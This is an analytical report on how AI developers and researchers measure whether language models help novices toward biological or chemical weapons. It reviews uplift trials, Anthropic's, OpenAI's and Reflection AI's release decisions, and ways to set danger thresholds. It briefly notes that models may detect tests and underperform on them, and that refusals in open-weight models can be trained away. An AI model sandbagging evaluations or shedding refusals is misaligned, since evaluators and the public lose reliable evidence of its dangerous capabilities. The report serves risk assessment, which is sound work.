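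Novices with models were right just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. That is a very large gain, of roughly three and a half times. The headline figure, 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because it is a ratio of odds, like the UK institute's figure of 4.7.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
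|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question on the tests in the table, while the experts had 15 to 30. The samples were also small. The novices' 27.7% on VCT comes from at most 120 answers, so the margin of error is at least eight points, which is more than the gap between them and the experts. The gap on HPCT is similarly uncertain. The evidence that models help novices is much stronger than the evidence that novices with models surpass experts.

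Models often did better alone than with a novice using them. The proportion of a model's ability that reaches its user can be written as

share passed on = (novices with models − novices without) / (models alone − novices without).

On HPCT this share is (41.3 − 10.4) / (41.1 − 10.4), or about 100%. On VCT it is about 58%, taking o3's published score of 43.8% as the score for models alone. On MBCT it can't exceed 51%, whatever the novices scored without models. These figures are rough, partly because the HPCT calculation uses the average model and the MBCT one appears to use the best. But a regulator could predict users' performance from a model's score only if this share were fairly stable, and these results give little reason to think it is.

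Novices with models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, compared with 21.1% for the best model working alone. This may be weak evidence that novices and models do better together, because a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped collecting data on that test early.

Models gave novices no measurable advantage on one long virology task. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody had to search for it. This suggests that much of the models' help on other tasks came from finding the right information, though this task's instructions were also flawed.

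The study also raises doubts about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of having trouble getting past the safeguards. That figure includes people who never mentioned the subject, and about a quarter reported at least one refusal. Even so, more people would presumably have complained if the safeguards had blocked much of the work.

### Novices in a laboratory

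By early 2025, o3 had outscored most virologists on VCT, but nobody knew whether such a model could help a novice do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The research group Active Site ran a large trial to answer this question, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

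The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, which probably made them better at using the models than most beginners.

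The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

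The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them, and Hong and colleagues had registered the main comparison in advance. These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, helped fund the study.

The numbers of successful participants in the table follow from the published percentages and ratios.

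| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Whole core sequence | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

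Of the participants with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where participants with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, those with models also had a higher success rate at this task (79.7% against 62.5%), a statistically significant difference.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were reached by more people with models than without. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a short summary of the trial, counts 16 out of 17.) These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps aren't independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a modest early lead can show up again at later steps. In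 a statistical model that allowed for this, the probability that AI had helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

### What nine completions can rule out

There were only nine completions in total, so a few people could have changed the result. Three more successes among the participants with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.38.

The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true success rate without models, the rate with them could plausibly be from under 2% to about 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out that models more than doubled a novice's chance of completing the sequence, or that they greatly reduced it. It does make a fivefold increase very unlikely for these models and tasks.

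Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would complete the sequence without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed roughly 350 people in each group.

The absolute success rate is more informative than the ratio. With 4 successes among 77 people, a true rate above about 13% is unlikely. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% for the group with models and 12% for the group without. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to do this work within eight weeks, but poor evidence about whether they helped a little.

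Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The estimate is a reasonable summary, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Nearly four-fifths of the successes came from measuring liquids and growing cells, so the data provided much less information about the harder tasks.

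A 1.42-fold gain per task could also compound. If it applied to three tasks independently, a person's chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. But the tasks aren't independent, since the same capable people tend to succeed at several, and the Bayesian estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Still, a real project would involve more stages than the trial did, so officials shouldn't treat a small gain per task as a small gain overall.

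In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a collective guess rather than a measurement, but it is useful because it tries to translate a trial result into a change in risk.

### Why the two studies differ

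Both studies used models of roughly the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models' age is a reason to be cautious about applying either result today, but it doesn't explain why novices gained so much more at a computer than in a laboratory.

The choice of tasks is part of the explanation. SecureBio filtered searchable questions out of VCT, which almost guaranteed that novices with only the internet would score badly. Tests built this way tend to show a large advantage for models. Nobody filtered the laboratory tasks in this way, and YouTube videos demonstrate much of the work in a laboratory. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells.

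Tacit knowledge probably explains some of the difference too. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how to handle a flask without contaminating it, which is hard to learn from text. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult for this reason, yet participants had a high success rate at it. It was also the task where models helped most clearly.

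Models helped least with molecular cloning. Participants had to select the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models frequently gave them wrong ones. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but got it right at a similar rate. Better models could fix this failure, since it often came from wrong information and had little to do with manual skill.

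Novices may also have used the models badly. Their use varied enormously, and 40% never uploaded an image (excluding uploads to Claude, which the researchers couldn't count), although photographs can help a model diagnose a problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't easily recognise a wrong answer or think of a good follow-up question. Multiple-choice tests don't require the second skill, because they supply the questions.

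If poor use were the main problem, heavier users should have done better. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one (an odds ratio of 1.39, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73). The UK institute reported such a link in its own laboratory work.

Low statistical power could have hidden a moderate benefit in the laboratory, but the tasks and the way people used the models probably explain more of the contrast. The laboratory result still doesn't measure all the help a model could give in the real world, because participants had a working laboratory and most of the materials, and did the core tasks separately. In a real attempt, a novice would also have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the tasks into one project, and a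 model might help with some of this.

### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. One example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also examine past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they list what a person needs for a technical project to succeed, all of which a language model can describe.

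They then asked three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recreating a dangerous virus. They report that the models gave accurate instructions, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

The argument depends on whether instructions alone are enough for someone who has never done the work. Conversations with a model can't settle that, and nobody in the study followed the instructions in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues' participants had stronger models, an equipped laboratory and eight weeks, and 73 of the 77 still failed to complete the core sequence. The bomb-maker is also a selected case, since people who tried and failed are much less likely to become examples. He also succeeded in chemistry, whereas a person working with living cells has to keep them alive for weeks.

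This is strong evidence against the claim that models can reliably guide a novice, but weaker evidence against the claim that tacit knowledge will keep the public safe. Nine of the 153 novices completed the sequence in at most 156 hours of laboratory time, five of them without any AI. Someone with a serious plan could work for much longer than a paid volunteer, and a threshold has to account for both the average participant and the few who succeed. Tacit knowledge seems to be a real barrier that some people can overcome with patience and good videos.

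*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues more broadly for caution about test results, because information is only one part of the chain leading to harm. It also argues that the language models then available gave no meaningful advantage over the internet in planning an attack. That claim looks dated after Zhang and colleagues' results, at least for the kinds of questions they used. The point about information still holds, and researchers still lack a good model of how better access to information changes the chance of an attack.

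Li and colleagues accept that equipment and materials may be the real bottleneck, but defend WMDP's focus on knowledge. They argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, and that some knowledge helps a person get around it. They add that someone who knows about more dangerous threats could do more damage in the rare cases where an attempt succeeds. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't show how much extra danger a ten-point rise in a score represents.

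### Experts and newer models

Models may help trained scientists more than they help novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields. A chemist moving into biology already knows how to keep records, run controls and spot an implausible answer. If such scientists gain more than beginners, a trial of novices would underestimate the danger.

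Developers have tested biologists with PhDs on written plans, but there seems to be no published controlled trial of whether language models help experts in a wet lab. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices, because experts are expensive and the tasks would have to be difficult enough that they sometimes fail. Publishing it would also be more sensitive, since a positive result would show which experts benefit and in what kind of work.

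*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small trial that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with OpenAI. Ten novices tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a standard and harmless exercise. OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT, including its o1 model, and Los Alamos paid for the research. The results leaned towards a benefit from AI but were not statistically significant.

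A trial that small could hardly have found a statistically significant difference. If five people had used a model and five had not, four successes in the first group and one in the second would still have fallen short of the usual standard for significance. The study is useful as practice for larger trials, but it adds very little evidence for or against uplift.

No published randomised trial appears to have tested novices in a wet lab with models released in 2026. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks of their trial. They finished it in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Any laboratory trial of this length will face the same lag, so waiting for one before each release would delay the release by months.

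Models' improvement since the trial may matter most for molecular cloning, where wrong DNA sequences held people back. Leading models have since saturated SecureBio's Fragment Design, a related computer-based test. Repeating only the cloning task with current models would take less time than repeating the whole trial. About 120 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 16% to 32%. If the success rate hardly rose despite much better scores on sequence tasks, that would be strong evidence against using those scores to predict help to novices.

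## Claude Opus 4 and later models: release decisions on inconclusive scores

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had given any earlier model. Anthropic's tests hadn't settled whether the model was dangerous. Its own laboratory evidence was a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. The large trial by Hong and colleagues wouldn't be published for another nine months, so Anthropic had to base its decision on written plans, question sets and expert opinion.

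### A threshold without a number

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities, requires stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model reaches the CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist" people who have only a basic scientific or technical education in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons.

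The definition puts no number on "significantly". It also uses "or", whereas Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, describes the same threshold as helping such people to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. A model that was very helpful at one stage and useless at the next would cross the threshold under the "or" wording, but probably not under the "and" wording. Opus 4 was roughly such a model, since outside experts found its answers more accurate and complete than before in some areas but still poor in other key parts of the process.

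The next level, ASL-4, applies to models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 fell well short of that level, partly because a specialist had questioned several versions of the model over two days and found it about as capable as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic sorts its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A dangerous model would almost certainly pass a rule-out test, so failing one is good evidence that a model is below the threshold. Rule-in tests are so hard that hardly any harmless model would pass, so passing one is good evidence that a model is dangerous.

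Suppose evaluators start out believing that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. With invented pass rates, the two kinds of test would change that belief as follows:

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Rule-in | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

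Passing the rule-out test raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 28%. Most of Anthropic's tests were of this kind, because rule-in tests usually require trials with people and are much harder to run. As models improve and pass more rule-out tests, evaluators lose evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger.

When test results are inconclusive, a model's safeguards depend on where the burden of proof lies. A company that adds stronger safeguards only when a test shows danger would release the model with ordinary protections, while a company that adds them unless a test rules danger out would release it with the stronger ones. Anthropic takes the second, more cautious approach. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the higher standard applies both to models that have reached a threshold and to models the company hasn't yet found to be "sufficiently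 far below" it.

Anthropic called its decision precautionary and said it didn't know whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections. That makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was, because the policy's wording seems to have required those protections if Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger.

The model is released under either approach. The threshold determined which safeguards Opus 4 would have, including classifiers that block harmful answers, rewards for people who find ways past them, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make the weights harder to steal.

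The Opus 4 scores also mattered less than the order of the documents suggests, because they didn't prompt the decision to use stronger protections. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model those protections even if it hadn't yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them with practice. The tests of Opus 4 could still have led Anthropic to relax that plan.

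### What the tests found

The system card lists seven biological tests for the ASL-3 threshold.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score, worrying from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
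| Private questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 |
| DNA design and screening evasion | Complete success for at least one of ten pathogens | No complete success |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Questioning by biosecurity experts | None | More risk at some stages, but critical errors remained |

Opus 4 crossed the VCT threshold and one of the two virology thresholds. But Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 under the ordinary protections even though it had also beaten the experts on VCT, so crossing that threshold had not settled the release decision before. Anthropic now calls the test saturated. This is true only of its use for ruling out dangerous capability, since Opus 4 was still far from a perfect score and VCT could still distinguish between stronger models.

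The virology task scores count the best of five attempts. If a model's attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a score of 72% would mean that about 22% of single attempts succeeded. On a different test, of creative but harmless biology, Opus 4 averaged 45% and reached 81% with the best of 30 attempts. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. That reason is sensible, and it might also apply to parts of the virology tasks.

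Some of the reassuring results are also weak. Anthropic considers the 33 private questions unreliable because people graded the answers by hand, and Opus 4 answered one fewer question correctly than its weaker predecessor. Anthropic ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools, which had improved models' scores on DNA and protein sequences in the government institutes' pilots. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the US and UK institutes. The system card therefore gives no scores for chemical weapons, one of the four kinds of weapon the threshold covers.

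Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, at the same time with only the ordinary protections. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, above the 50% limit for ruling danger out and in the range where Anthropic's rules call for more evaluation. It also beat the experts on VCT. Anthropic found the virology scores reassuring because they were below the level for ruling danger in, but that is the wrong test when danger is supposed to be ruled out. The other evidence did favour Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic reached it by weighing all the results together, and the numerical limits alone wouldn't have supported it.

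### Between 2.8 and 5

The acquisition-planning trial came closest to measuring uplift. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for obtaining a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group averaged 25%, participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

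Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below 2.8, the level at which Anthropic had said risk would remain acceptable, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to rule out ASL-3. That was a reasonable judgement given the size of the trial, because the true ratio could plausibly be well above 2.8. The system card gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If those are 95% margins, the plausible range for the ratio is about 1.4 to 4.4. If they describe the spread between participants, the range is roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

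The upper limit of 5 is odder. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique by Ho and Berg (2025), points out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%, which no model could reach if the maximum is 100%. Anthropic also gives an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which seems to mean an average score of 80%. On that reading, risk in this trial was acceptable up to a score of 70% and worrying from 80%, and this 10-point gap was smaller than the margin of error on either group's score.

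The ratio also depends heavily on the score of the control group, which worked without the model. If that group had averaged 12%, the bottom of its range, the same 63% would have been an uplift of more than 5. If it had averaged 38%, the top of its range, the uplift would have been about 1.7, the same as Sonnet 4's. A developer that wants a stable threshold should either use a much larger control group or state the threshold as a score rather than a ratio.

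The trial had faults, but Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial only for Anthropic and not for any of the six other developers it covers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Epoch's critique and the case for precaution

After the release of Opus 4, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, examined eight developers' biological tests. It concluded that the tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the protections.

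Like Li and colleagues, Epoch considers a low benchmark score reassuring but a high one ambiguous. By mid-2025, models had saturated most of the public benchmarks. Epoch makes a partial exception for VCT, which it finds much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because its questions are difficult and concern practical laboratory problems.

Epoch also complains that developers describe their private tests so briefly that outsiders mostly have to trust them. The danger of helping an attacker explains some of this secrecy, but it hardly explains why Anthropic didn't give the range of possible scores in its trial. Trust is a poor substitute for detail because a developer that finds a danger makes extra work for itself, and so has a reason not to look too hard. Anthropic does fairly well by comparison, with ten biological tests for Opus 4 against OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch found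 no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The sceptics' best objections are that written tests barely measure manual skill or access to a laboratory. Epoch thinks these objections have some merit but aren't decisive, since expert virologists don't consider manual skill clearly more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. It suggests thorough laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of one for each release.

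The case for acting anyway rests on the difference between the cost of safeguards and the cost of an attack. Safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the model would otherwise contribute to an attack, *r* the share of the harm that the safeguards would prevent, *H* the harm, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Suppose they cost $50 million and would prevent half of a $100 billion loss. They would be worthwhile if *p* were above 0.1%. None of Anthropic's seven tests could show that the chance was lower than that, and waiting for proof of danger would have meant running the risk in the meantime. The decision was also easy to reverse. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold.

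I think this argument is broadly sound for Opus 4, but it has no obvious stopping point. With the same invented numbers, it would also have applied to Sonnet 4 and perhaps Sonnet 3.7. *C* includes the burden on biologists whose legitimate questions the classifiers block, and it grows as a company protects more models. Anthropic reduces *C* by exempting vetted organisations from some of the blocking.

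The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues makes the decision look more cautious in hindsight. Even the top of its estimated range for uplift on the core sequence, 2.62, is below Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8. But the trial covered only the laboratory stages, so the overall uplift could still have been above 2.8 if a model also helped with planning and supplies.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

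OpenAI faced the same problem two months later, in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of "High" in biology and chemistry. It treated the system as "High" as a precaution and released it with the safeguards for that level.

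The two companies thus made nearly the same decision under differently worded rules, and neither had a result confirming that its model was dangerous. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used those of 2023, so OpenAI's danger threshold is slightly easier to reach.

Both precautions have lasted. Marshall and colleagues report that OpenAI still classifies GPT-5.5 as "High", and that Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Google DeepMind uses an intermediate alert threshold. It found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached this threshold but remained below the critical level for these weapons, and it added precautionary safeguards. An alert level is a good idea for tests like these, because it lets a company respond to an inconclusive result without declaring the model dangerous or safe.

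### Judgement after saturation

By 2026 Anthropic was using two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds make a known type of weapon, and CB-2 covers helping experts pursue novel ones. According to Marshall and colleagues, Opus 4.8 has the stronger protections because it could plausibly provide CB-1 help, but Anthropic judged that it doesn't cross CB-2.

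Question sets provide little evidence for a judgement about CB-2, because they measure whether a model knows what specialists know, and a novel weapon would by definition require something specialists haven't done. Anthropic had already faced this problem with Opus 4. The company's test of creative biology had no finished human baseline and no clear passing score, and some of its computational tasks could be solved by looking up published results.

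The older thresholds were of little use for judging Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public because of its cyber abilities. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, gives its VCT score as 57.4%, compared with 48.3% for Opus 4.6. The model scored 81% and 94% on the two long virology tasks, and both scores would have counted as confirming the danger under the 2025 rules.

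The opposing evidence came from trials in which experts graded people's work. In a virology trial, plans by participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In another trial, experts judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. These findings are more relevant than quiz scores but noisier. Participants with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than those with Opus 4.6. If differences between participants or graders can produce a gap of that size, a similar drop for the next model would be weak evidence of greater capability.

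Anthropic also relies on comparisons between its own models. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) reasoned that Opus 4.1 wasn't "notably more capable" than Opus 4 and so didn't need a new round of threshold tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, the company's most capable general-access model at the time.

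This saves a lot of testing, and comparing each model with the most capable one is safer than comparing it with the one before. If a company ignored improvements of up to 5% at each release, five releases could add up to a 28% improvement without triggering a new assessment. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. But the comparison is reliable only if the most capable model was assessed well, and "overall" capability isn't the right standard for biology, because a model could be weaker than Fable 5 on average and still better at diagnosing a failed virology experiment.

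The pace of releases is a large part of the reason for these shortcuts. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are dated 28 May and 24 July 2026, just over eight weeks apart. In September Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and then Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a lower-cost complement to Opus 5.5. A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' wouldn't fit between releases this close together.

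### Beam and the "Limited" rating

Reflection AI made a different decision about its model Beam, which had similar scores. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the company made Beam's weights public on 16 October 2026, along with recipes for the later stages of its training. Two former DeepMind researchers founded the American company in 2024, and the chipmaker Nvidia backs it, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*.

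Reflection AI rated Beam's effect as "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons. Under its Open Safety Framework, this means that Beam doesn't materially favour attackers over defenders or add to the threats that comparable models with public weights already pose. A very capable model can therefore still be rated "Limited". Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of VCT, well above the experts' average. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 would have counted that score as reaching the threshold, but Reflection AI considered it unremarkable because models that anyone can download had scored as high or higher.

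For chemistry, Reflection AI used the 408 public WMDP questions and an outside assessment. Beam scored 62.4% on the questions, or about 50% after the usual correction for guessing. Uncorrected scores for the models compared ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. These results support the claim that Beam isn't unusual among its competitors, but four-option questions that have been public since 2024 are weak evidence about its ability to help someone make a chemical weapon.

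Reflection AI also ran a small trial with people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, using only their assigned model. Nemesys Insights, one of the firms behind B3, built the scoring rubric with two outside specialists.

The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant, and concludes only that neither model gives novices material uplift.

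Even that conclusion is too strong, because the trial had no internet-only group and so couldn't measure uplift over the internet. Ten people are also too few to rule out occasional success. If a quarter of all novices could produce a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would still include no one who could about 6% of the time. The score of 56 may be the most important result, because an attacker needs only one good plan, and the participant who earned it had no scientific education and got that far in an afternoon with a model that was already public.

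Reflection AI's account of the trial doesn't mention removing Beam's refusals, whereas Anthropic tested Claude with its safeguards off. On BioTIER, Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts, the second-best result among 13 models with public weights. It refused the most dangerous tier slightly less often than the middle one (62.9% against 67.3%). Refusals may therefore have lowered Beam's scores in the trial, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by further training. Models may also detect a test or underperform on it, so a low score is weak evidence of safety.

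The argument for releasing Beam is that withholding it would have denied attackers very little. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already available, do about as well on most of the biology tests, and refuse far fewer dangerous requests. This is a fair argument for one model, but it works less well as a general rule because each release raises the baseline for judging the next.

Releasing a model's weights publicly also gives up the control that made Anthropic's precaution easy to defend. If researchers discover next year that a better prompt or a little extra training makes Opus 4 much more helpful to an attacker, Anthropic can tighten its classifiers or withdraw the model, but Reflection AI can't recall the copies of Beam that people have downloaded. A developer giving up this control should have stronger evidence than one keeping it, but Reflection AI had weaker evidence. The company says it is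 in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Outsiders also had little chance to object before the release. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reported ten days beforehand that Reflection AI planned to publish its safety results alongside the weights. Publishing them a month earlier would have let other researchers point out the missing control group. The company could then have added ten people with only internet access, and ten with a version of Beam trained not to refuse, before it irreversibly released the weights.

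## How a government could state a danger threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI each judged their own models by rules they wrote themselves. A government writing its own rule would have to decide what to measure, where to set the threshold and how sure it must be before acting. It could state the threshold in at least five ways, shown here with invented rules.

| Form | An invented rule | What an evaluator has to measure |
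|---|---|---|
| Score cut-off | The model scores below 50% on a named question set | The model's answers, with safeguards off |
| Multiple of uplift | Novices succeed at most twice as often with the model as with the internet alone | The work of two groups of people |
| Described scenario | The model can't guide a novice through making a known weapon | Everything available, weighed by experts |
| Maximum rate of dangerous answers | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | The model's answers, with safeguards on |
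| Probability of harm | The model adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic | The whole chain, including how many people would try |

### Scores and multiples

A score cut-off is the easiest rule to apply. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, includes a 52-question test on troubleshooting real laboratory protocols. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and the researchers set their warning level at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, which about one expert in five would exceed. With twelve people, that level falls between the third-best and fourth-best scores, so one unusually good or tired expert can move it. If twelve experts are chosen at random, there is a 7% chance that all of them score below the true 80th percentile for such experts.

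The paper also shows that "expert level" can mean several things. It compares models with the 80th percentile of experts on one test (54%), with the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test (22%), and with the experts' most common answers on a third test (80%). A law that said only "expert level" would leave the evaluator to choose among these. A law would also have to require tests with the safeguards off. On one set of long-form questions, where the experts' baseline was about 20%, OpenAI's released models scored roughly zero because they refused every question.

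A multiple of uplift is closer to what officials care about, since it measures people's success. Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5 for its planning trial are the clearest real example. But a multiple doesn't show the starting rate. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates that a future AI system that coaches people in the laboratory might raise the share able to synthesise a virus from 1% to 11% among science and engineering graduates, and from 20% to 40% among biologists with laboratory PhDs. The graduates' elevenfold rise would exceed a limit of "no more than five times" and the biologists' doubling would not, although the biologists' rate went up by twice as many percentage points. Righetti therefore states the threshold for graduates as a difference of ten percentage points, which seems the better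 choice when the starting rate is low and uncertain.

Any rule about uplift also needs a comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues, who concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. The exercise had no internet-only group, so its results couldn't show how many times better people did with a language model than with the internet alone.

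### Yellow lines and red lines

Most companies define a threshold by describing a scenario rather than setting a number. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy in its original review used capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help develop biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" level is an example. A described scenario stays usable even after models score near the maximum on a question set, but somebody has to decide when help counts as "meaningful" or "significant".

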